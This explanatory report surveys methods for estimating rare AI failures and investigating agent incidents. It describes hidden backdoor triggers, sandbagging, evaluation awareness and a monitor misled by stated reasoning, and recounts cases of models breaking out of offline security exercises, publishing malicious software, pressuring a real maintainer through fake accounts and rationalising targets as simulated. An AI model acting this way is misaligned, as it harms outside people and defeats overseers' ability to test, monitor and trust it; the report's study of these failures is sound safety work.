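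| One | Opens it in 2% | Opens it in 0.1% |
| Two | Opens it in 15% | Opens it in 0.1% |
| All three | Deletes the backups in 50% | Deletes the backups in 100% |

A search can make progress in the middle column because each added condition makes the agent behave worse. In the last column, the agent's behavior doesn't change until the final condition is added. The search has no gradient there, meaning no small change brings the score closer to a failure, so it does no better than guessing. If each of the three clues has a 1% chance of being convincing, a searcher who can tell when a single clue has worked needs about 300 attempts to get all three right, while one who sees only whether the backups survive needs about a million. A fuzzer has the same problem with a program that compares four bytes in a single step.

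Setting the computer's clock to 2032 might not be enough to simulate that year convincingly. Hilton points out that if testers change the dates on newspaper articles, an intelligent model will probably detect the test from other details that don't fit. A trigger based on a cryptographic hash function is even harder to reproduce in a test. A hash function turns any text into a string of digits that is easy to compute but practically impossible to work backward from. If a model misbehaves only when its input hashes to a long run of zeros, no feasible search will find such an input.

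A clean result from a directed search is good evidence against failures that have near misses. If the agent never opens the backup folder when the disk is full and it has an hour left, it probably won't delete the backups when it has half an hour left. The same search gives almost no evidence about a failure with an isolated trigger, such as the year being 2032. Researchers have planted such triggers deliberately, including the secret string that unlocked the full abilities of the sandbagging model Cedar, but nobody knows how often ordinary training produces one.

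### Estimating a probability without an example

ARC hopes to avoid the search altogether. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that testers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe from its internal structure, without finding a single input on which it does so. The plan has roughly these steps:

1. Testers describe a wide range of inputs instead of one convincing fake. For the 2032 model, they might randomize the president's name and every other detail they can't predict, so that a tiny share of the documents would convince the model.
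2. They write a program, the catastrophe detector, that decides whether an output is catastrophic.
3. An algorithm works out how this range of inputs spreads through the network, layer by layer, and calculates how often the detector would go off.
4. Developers choose or train the model to make that estimate as small as possible.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows with an example how much this could save. Suppose that the detector goes off only when three things are true of the output, and that each is true one time in a million, independently of the others. The probability of a catastrophe is then

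10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million. Hilton describes the same idea for the 2032 model. An algorithm would identify three neurons, each of which detects one clue, and determine that the bad behavior would follow if all three became active at once. This wouldn't require finding the text that activates them.

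The argument depends heavily on the three things being independent. If a single clue makes all three true together, the real probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

ARC makes a good case that such estimates, even if rough, could distinguish a safe model from one that only pretends to be safe, because the two models' probabilities of catastrophe on test inputs should differ greatly. The pretending model will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability is small but not negligible. A safe model almost never causes a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophes take complicated, deliberate action.

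The other gaps are harder to close. ARC doesn't yet know how to build a good enough catastrophe detector. Testers also have to choose a range of inputs that includes the trigger. When an audience member asked how to do this, Hilton suggested randomizing the details. That is easier than creating inputs that convincingly appear to come from 2032, but testers still have to randomize the right details.

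### ARC's experiments on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this hope on language models with one, two and four layers. They used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe and asked how often the model would rank a chosen token, such as "tree", as the most likely next token after random text. They used eight kinds of random text, including Python code, Spanish words and strings of hexadecimal digits.

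The study measured the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. It then selected up to 256 target tokens for each kind of input, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random testing would rarely have produced a target token.

They compared two families of method. The first was importance sampling. Its simpler version changes the probability of each input token separately:

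q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(s(x) / T)

Here p(x) is the token's normal probability, s(x) is roughly how much the token raises the target's score on average, and T controls how strongly the method favors tokens with high s(x). The other version takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

The second family, activation extrapolation, records the model's last activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from them, without looking for an input that produces the target. One version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The better version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns about 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce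 the target. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the formula penalizes underestimates, which are falsely reassuring, more than overestimates. The table gives average scores over the eight kinds of text.

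| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better at every size, but no method was accurate. A tester would get a loss of 1.48 by overestimating every probability about elevenfold. The losses also understate the error a real tester would face, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. The estimates needed some correction because many were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite.

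Hilton calls importance sampling black-box but admits that the label is a little arbitrary, since both versions use gradients computed from the model's weights. The result therefore favors searching for inputs over extrapolating from activations, but it doesn't show that testers don't need the weights.

Quadratic logit decomposition stopped improving with extra runs while it was still worse than importance sampling, evidently because it assumes independence. ARC remains interested in such methods because importance sampling has to find at least one triggering input. If a model outputs the hash of its input, for example, we can estimate the probability of a chosen hash by treating the hash as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

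### What researchers have published since

The ranking looks less settled two years later, after Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on the same models and texts in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They designed a family of scores that can handle an estimate of zero, so they didn't have to correct the estimates first. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned exactly zero, which is also what a tester would get from a model that could never produce the output.

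They also introduced a new method that applies multilevel splitting to activations. It draws activations from a statistical model of ordinary ones, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer one. When the score penalized underestimates severely, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer it for that reason. The new method sometimes gave estimates that were far too low because its statistical model didn't match the extremes of the real activations.

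ARC has moved to simpler networks, where it can prove results. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random, untrained weights. They calculate statistics of the neurons' activations without running any input through the network. These statistics include each neuron's average activation, how the activations vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. They then work out how each layer changes these statistics.

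With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had 10 to 100 times less squared error than random sampling for the same amount of computation. They did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,700 sample runs, their typical error was under 30% for events with a probability near 1 in 570,000. Sampling would almost certainly have missed these events. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

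None of this yet applies to trained models, whose weights are not random. AIcrowd, which is running a contest on random networks with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the plan, describes a missing step between random and trained networks, which is to identify the structure that training adds and pass it to the estimator. ARC has no nontrivial example of this step that it fully understands.

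For now, a developer with a clean result can't use ARC's methods to estimate how likely a hidden catastrophe is. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who returned to lead ARC that year, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also sees a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail.

### Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

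Jones and colleagues have a method that works on commercial models today, though for a narrower problem. They measure how likely each test query is to produce the harmful output, even if it never does so during the test. They then use the queries with the highest likelihoods to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment will be to produce it.

If p is a query's probability of producing the output, its score is

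ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Let ψₙ be the score that only one query in n exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

log(1/n) = a · ψₙ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In an invented test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The line implies that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a third, each time n grows tenfold.

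| One query in | Has at least this chance of causing the failure | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen nothing wrong.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving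 answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or attackers change their behavior. They also warn that a small test may not include scores extreme enough for the straight line to hold. The line would not hold for an isolated trigger. If one query in 10 million leads a model to infer that the year is 2032, the scores of the other queries don't reflect it, and the fitted line will miss the jump.

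### Find, target, certify

A clean result becomes more useful when it comes with an upper limit on the failure rate. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes how to get such a limit for robots, drones and vehicles from a directed search, which ordinarily gives no failure rate at all. DNV is a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. Its workflow has three stages:

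1. **Find.** A statistical model learns from each test where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions seems to lie, and picks the next test where it would learn most.
2. **Target.** Testers draw a share α of the remaining tests from the region where failures seem likely. They draw the rest from normal operating conditions.
3. **Certify.** They reweight the results by importance sampling and compute a limit that the true failure rate stays below with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

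Mixing in normal conditions protects the estimate from a bad guess about where failures lie. If t(x) is the targeted distribution and p(x) the normal one, each test comes from

q(x) = α · t(x) + (1 − α) · p(x)

Since q(x) is at least (1 − α) · p(x), the weight p(x)/q(x) is at most 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is one half. An unexpected failure therefore can't badly distort the estimate, as it can when testers sample only where they expect failures.

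DNV reports tighter limits than random testing gave in two simulated case studies, a car that must brake behind another and a drone that must stay within a range of heights. In both, failures occur near a boundary that the statistical model can learn. For failures elsewhere, only the tests drawn from normal conditions count as evidence. With α at one half, about 500 of 1,000 tests come from normal conditions, so the testers can rule out an unsuspected failure only down to a rate of about 3/500, or 0.6%, compared with about 0.3% if all 1,000 did.

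DNV also notes that any such limit holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the assumed operating conditions are right.

### When deployment differs from the tests

Those conditions can fail even for a company like Waymo, which tests its software in simulation on a huge scale. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 of its driverless taxis because it could let the cars drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such violations since the start of the school year, some of them after a software update meant to solve the problem.

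Traffic law explicitly forbids this behavior, so the requirement was known in advance, and the situation was common, since school buses stop on American streets every weekday. Clean simulated runs with school buses are good evidence only if the simulated buses stop, signal and block the view as real ones do. Running the same simulation more times would not have fixed a mismatch between simulated and real buses.

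If full disks and deadlines coincide 100 times as often at one customer as in the test jobs, the maintenance agent's limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 for that customer, even if the simulator is perfect. Tests can also differ from their descriptions. For example, Anthropic accidentally ran cybersecurity evaluations with internet access.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness does more damage, because it can make the test unrepresentative in exactly the cases that matter. Suppose that an agent would delete backups in a share r of real jobs but never does so when it recognizes a test. If it fails to recognize a test with probability e, the testers see deletions at the rate

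e · r

and n clean runs limit r only to about 3/(e · n). In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 missed at most 1.1% of conventional tests. If the maintenance agent were as good at this during the job itself, only about 3,300 of the 300,000 clean runs would count. The limit on r would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. If the agent also behaved well whenever it was merely unsure, there might be no useful limit at all.

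More realistic tests help by raising e, but models are getting better at telling tests from real use. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8, when asked, could do this with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Christiano writes that AI systems are "already fully aware that they are being evaluated". He worries most about a model with ambitious long-term goals, which would have a reason to look as well behaved as possible in every test.

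A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily change its behavior, and one that mistakes a real situation for a test can behave worse, since it may think its actions have no real victims. But a tester who has only clean transcripts can't tell a safe agent from one that behaves well because it knows it is being watched.

The nonprofit evaluator METR faced this problem when it examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In its October 2026 "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report", METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that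 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reasoning gives clean test results a limited role. A model that can't carry out a catastrophe is safe regardless of what it would do if it could, but this argument stops holding as models become more capable. The case for safety must then rest on evidence about how the model would behave, and METR found that evidence too weak to support it.

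### What a clean look inside a model adds

If auditors also examine the agent's activations and find nothing alarming, how much safer should its developer feel? The answer depends on how often the tool would have found a problem that was there. Suppose that the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is dangerous, and that the tool never raises false alarms. After a clean result, the chance is

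0.1 · m / (0.1 · m + 0.9)

where m is the share of dangerous agents that the tool misses. Auditors with natural language autoencoders found the hidden motive in Anthropic's reward-hacking model at most 15% of the time. A tool that good would lower the developer's suspicion from 10% to only 8.6%. One that caught nine dangerous agents in ten would lower it to 1.1%. To get to 1 in 1,000, the tool could miss fewer than one in a hundred.

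Nobody can measure m for natural misalignment, because there is no collection of naturally dangerous agents to test the tools on. There are reasons to expect m to be high for the rarest catastrophes. ARC notes that the data used to train a sparse autoencoder probably contains no catastrophic inputs, so the autoencoder may never learn the features that matter on such inputs. A computation triggered only in 2032 may also leave no trace in the activations on today's jobs. An auditor could look for it in the weights instead, but ARC's researcher notes that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. This is why ARC wants to watch structure form during training. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to scramble a computation that well, so the typical case may be far from this worst case.

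Nanda supported using such tools anyway because their mistakes should differ from those of behavioral tests. But if both methods fail for the same reason, such as a trigger that is missing from both the test jobs and the recorded activations, the second clean result adds almost nothing to the first.

Auditors can also use a model's internals to decide how far to trust a clean behavioral result. In training runs of Opus 4.8, the model speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in about 0.1% of cases. When Anthropic translated a sample of activations into words, it found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of the sample. The translation may sometimes be wrong, and awareness of a grader is often harmless. But a similar check on the maintenance agent would let testers set aside the runs where it seemed to know it was being tested and calculate their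 limit from the rest.

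## Which approach identifies the cause?

Once an agent has done damage, its developer has a record of the run and needs to find out why it happened, rather than search for a failure. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both had such runs to explain. Anthropic used behavioral and white-box methods on the same transcripts, so we can compare what each type of method contributed.

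### Four break-ins during security exercises

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. Each model was working alone on a capture-the-flag exercise, where it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. An outside partner had built the exercises, and the instructions didn't say which systems were in scope.

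| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the internet early on | Published malicious software, then entered a company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a neighboring system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognized a company's name |
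| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the secret | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and altered user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside system and collected passwords | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a security exercise that showed signs of being both real and simulated and had no intended solution within its bounds. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident last and has assessed it only briefly.

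In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and it is most concerned about Mythos 5.

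### Was the model's own explanation believable?

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have known that it was not, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions, treated it as simulated for 72%, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

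The comparison somewhat disadvantages the model in the incident, because nobody had asked it whether each output was real and, unlike the copies, it had been told there was no internet access. But even when it took a position, it chose "real" only about once in 70 times, and it never tested the question systematically. It interpreted signs of the real internet as evidence of an elaborate simulation, and further evidence can't correct a model that reasons this way.

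Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the malicious software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 of about 1,880 and later to almost zero, although evidence that the systems were real kept accumulating.

Some of the answers also depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would see, and in 13% otherwise. When it conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%.

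These results are good evidence that the model reasoned badly, but they don't show whether the bad reasoning caused the attack. The model may have attacked because it had reasoned its way to believing it was in a simulation, or it may have been going to attack anyway and produced the belief to justify doing so. Its statements don't show which happened, because they would look much the same in both cases.

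### Editing the run and starting again

*Counterfactual resampling* tests such causes directly. Investigators choose a moment in the recorded run, change one thing the model has seen, and have the model continue from there many times. They compare these continuations with continuations of the unedited run. In longer continuations, another model simulates the tool results, so the agent's actions don't reach any real system.

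This is a behavioral experiment. The investigator needs the transcript and a way to sample from the model, but doesn't have to read its activations. A simple version is rerunning the maintenance agent's job without the deadline.

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 stronger hints that its surroundings were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. When the model was about to commit to its plan, these hints raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of continuations with or without the hints. At an earlier point, it did so in 74% to 89% of continuations, depending on the condition, and the hints again had no clear effect. In one continuation, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation,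 and proceeded "regardless".

A plain statement in the tool output that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulation, worked better. With that line present, Mythos 5 never continued along its original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish the software instead.

Anthropic also inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The message's effect depended on how recently the model had read it.

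| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The user's instruction was the same each time, and only a few turns of the model's own work separated the best result from the worst. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum" and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. If so, the model's existing course of action was part of the cause, and its belief that it was in a simulation was partly a result of it.

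An edit can stop a behavior without identifying its cause. For example, the statement that the host was real may have corrected a false belief, or the model may have taken it as a hint to stay away. The edited runs also contain everything the model had already done, so some of the misbehavior may continue what came before. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, which is hard to avoid when momentum is one of the suspected causes.

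### Similar attacks with different causes

Resampling was most informative when Anthropic applied it to the other models, because it separated incidents that look alike in a log of commands.

Opus 4.7 already thought that its target was a real company, which would explain why a domain registration record showing a business several years old made no difference. The model acted on the company's systems in about 67% of continuations with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was only reading. A firmer note from the user reduced it to zero. So the model's actions depended on a barely examined belief that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had authorized the attack, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

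It was mostly luck that the internal research model stopped when it recognized a real company, though stopping looked like good judgment. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. It never did when an invented company name replaced the real one, so the name did affect its behavior.

Whether such a model would eventually stop depends on how correlated its decisions are from one stretch of actions to the next, which Anthropic could not determine. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions are strongly correlated, a model that continues once may continue indefinitely.

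Another edit to the instructions allowed the internal model to end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model then quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, in every continuation from that point. This suggests a safeguard that is easy to add, though Anthropic reports the result only for this model. A working exit might also have helped the early Opus 4.6, which tried to give up eight times.

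### AISI's sixteen clarifications

AISI had its own incident in July 2026, during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

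In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of edit. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a written summary to stay within its context limit. In the summary from just before the attack, they replaced words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was simulated, with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 either resumed its work from the edited summary, with simulated tools, or answered questions about the situation.

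After about four clarifications, the model's output more often than not described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But even with all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the original route every time, but differences between the setups could explain the discrepancy. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output and followed the model for five turns. AISI put its clarifications in a summary of past work and allowed up to 50 turns, enough for the model's own activity to outweigh them. AISI also counted preparations as continuing the attack, while Anthropic's count of zero covers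 only the original route. The safest reading is that a clear, recent statement has a strong effect that can't be relied on to last.

Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The results depended on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

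They also catalogued 15 invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 34% it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12% it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

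All the clearly invalid arguments were for the conclusion "simulated". Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. The imbalance might partly be due to the maintainer really being human, which made sound arguments for that conclusion easy to find. But Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

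### What the activations added

If Mythos 5 registered, without saying so, that it was on the real internet, its activations might show it. Anthropic examined them with two tools. The natural language autoencoder describes activations in words, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

The model explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions contained a "this is real" signal, even though the surrounding text didn't raise the possibility that the environment was real. The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

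Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. For 103 answers (4%), the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing".

Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the lens scores only single words. The descriptions that suggest rationalization, such as "building a justification", might merely describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for why it was in a simulation.

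The word "real" is ambiguous too. In one of Anthropic's examples, the description refers to a real payment page having loaded, which could just mean that the page worked. The 19% figure would be more persuasive if Anthropic also gave the rate for runs in which the environment truly was simulated. Even a much stronger signal would show only that the model represented a doubt. To show that the doubt affected its behavior, or that something else overrode it, investigators would have to change the activations and see what the model did next.

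Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and interpretability, because both are sensitive to details of the setup and their results are more open to interpretation.

That ranking is surprising because the investigation began by correcting a mistake about stated reasoning. The same reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages and tool use, it flagged about 50%.

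The ranking makes more sense as a claim about how well researchers can read each kind of evidence. They can see that a sentence appears in the model's reasoning, but a sentence produced by an autoencoder may be made up. Anthropic also relied on AI graders to classify most of the outputs, so it is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as those from resampling. A grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions. Resampling therefore seems better for deciding what caused an action, even though a single transcript is easier to understand.

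### An internal cause that passed a test

Examining a model's internals has given a firmer answer about the cause in another case. Researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code could also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside the model.

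Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after the harmful training, and picked out the features that had become more active. Several seemed to represent a type of character, or persona. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, which was also active on text from morally questionable characters.

The researchers then tested the feature by steering. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common. The feature's activity could also help predict whether a model would be misaligned. The steering results are much better evidence than a label or a description, because the researchers changed the suspected cause in both directions and the behavior changed with it.

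The researchers who chose the harmful training themselves had advantages over Anthropic's investigators. Because they had chosen it, they could compare a model from just before that training with one from just after. They could also measure the behavior repeatedly in short answers. Mythos 5 misbehaved over nearly 1,900 actions, after training on a huge variety of tasks, and there is no otherwise identical version without the fault.

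The result also doesn't fully explain the computation, since other features may contribute. We shouldn't expect a toxic persona behind every harmful act. Mythos 5 wrote like a diligent contestant, and a similar search of its activations might find a feature for persistence, or for the idea that nothing done in an exercise matters.

### Bad agents and impossible tasks

In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the exercise had become impossible before the model attacked anyone. Developers need to know when a task is impossible, because an agent can't learn to solve it. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes faulty agents from impossible tasks without looking inside the agent.

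In one of their examples, an agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping on lava. If it steps on lava, the agent may have learned from a model of the world that left lava out, or the lava may block every route. AIProbe tells these cases apart as follows:

1. It generates varied grids and tasks. It divides the range of each setting, such as grid size or number of lava tiles, into equal intervals and samples from every interval, so that no part of a range goes untested.
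2. A separate planner tries to solve each task. It has the same possible actions as the agent but doesn't use the agent's model or rewards. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator, favoring states that look closer to the goal.
3. The agent attempts the tasks that the planner solved. If it fails one of them, AIProbe blames the agent. If the planner found no safe solution, AIProbe blames the environment.

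Like the second agent in the regret method, the planner shows whether success was possible. Mehta and colleagues report that AIProbe found more errors, and more distinct errors, than leading alternatives across five test domains. By design, AIProbe doesn't identify which part of the agent's model or training is at fault, or why a task has no solution.

The planner's result is also more certain when it finds a safe plan than when it finds none. A safe plan proves that the task can be solved, but the planner searches only to a limited depth, so it may miss a plan that is too long. AIProbe relies on the assumption that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which holds for a lava grid but much less well for servers and people.

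A language-model agent complicates the diagnosis because it can always stop and report a problem. If that counts as an acceptable outcome, even an impossible task has a safe response, and an agent that attacks a stranger instead has failed. For the internal research model, both diagnoses are correct because the environment made success impossible and the model responded badly. A tool that returned only "environment error" would have missed the model's failure.

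### Does the behavior come back in new situations?

Resampling starts from one recorded run, so its findings may apply only to that run. To test how general the behavior was, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of bounds. An automated auditor ran them on several models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and Opus 5 in 31%.

AISI separately built 100 scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

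| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The columns measure different acts, so their numbers need not match. Both show that the Mythos 5 incident was not isolated and that the situation alone doesn't explain it, because other models behaved much better under similar conditions. AISI also found the behavior in a non-Anthropic model, GPT-6 Astra, which attempted delivery in 32% of runs.

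The reason the newer Claude models did better is harder to identify. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. When the models held back, Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. Without those obstacles, Mythos 5 would probably attack more often.

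In Anthropic's replication, every model that did severe harm had said something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 said the whole environment was fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but claimed the people were bots or actors. This time the belief in a simulation was correct, so the replication can't show how the models would act on the real internet.

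Anthropic also kept the recorded run but swapped in other models. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined the next step in about 23% of samples, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But at a decision point in the internal research model's run, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. A single comparison would therefore have made Opus 5 look either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, depending on which run was used.

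### What in training was responsible?

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It did find milder examples in 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, where the model recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it, for example by reasoning that the tests wouldn't check. If training had been rewarding this habit, we would expect it to become more common, but it fell from 3.4% to 2.0% of episodes over the course of training.

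A rarer pattern resembles the incident more closely. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the website or application it was using was simulated. Most of these episodes came from faulty computer-use tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would explain much of the behavior, but this pattern also became less common during training.

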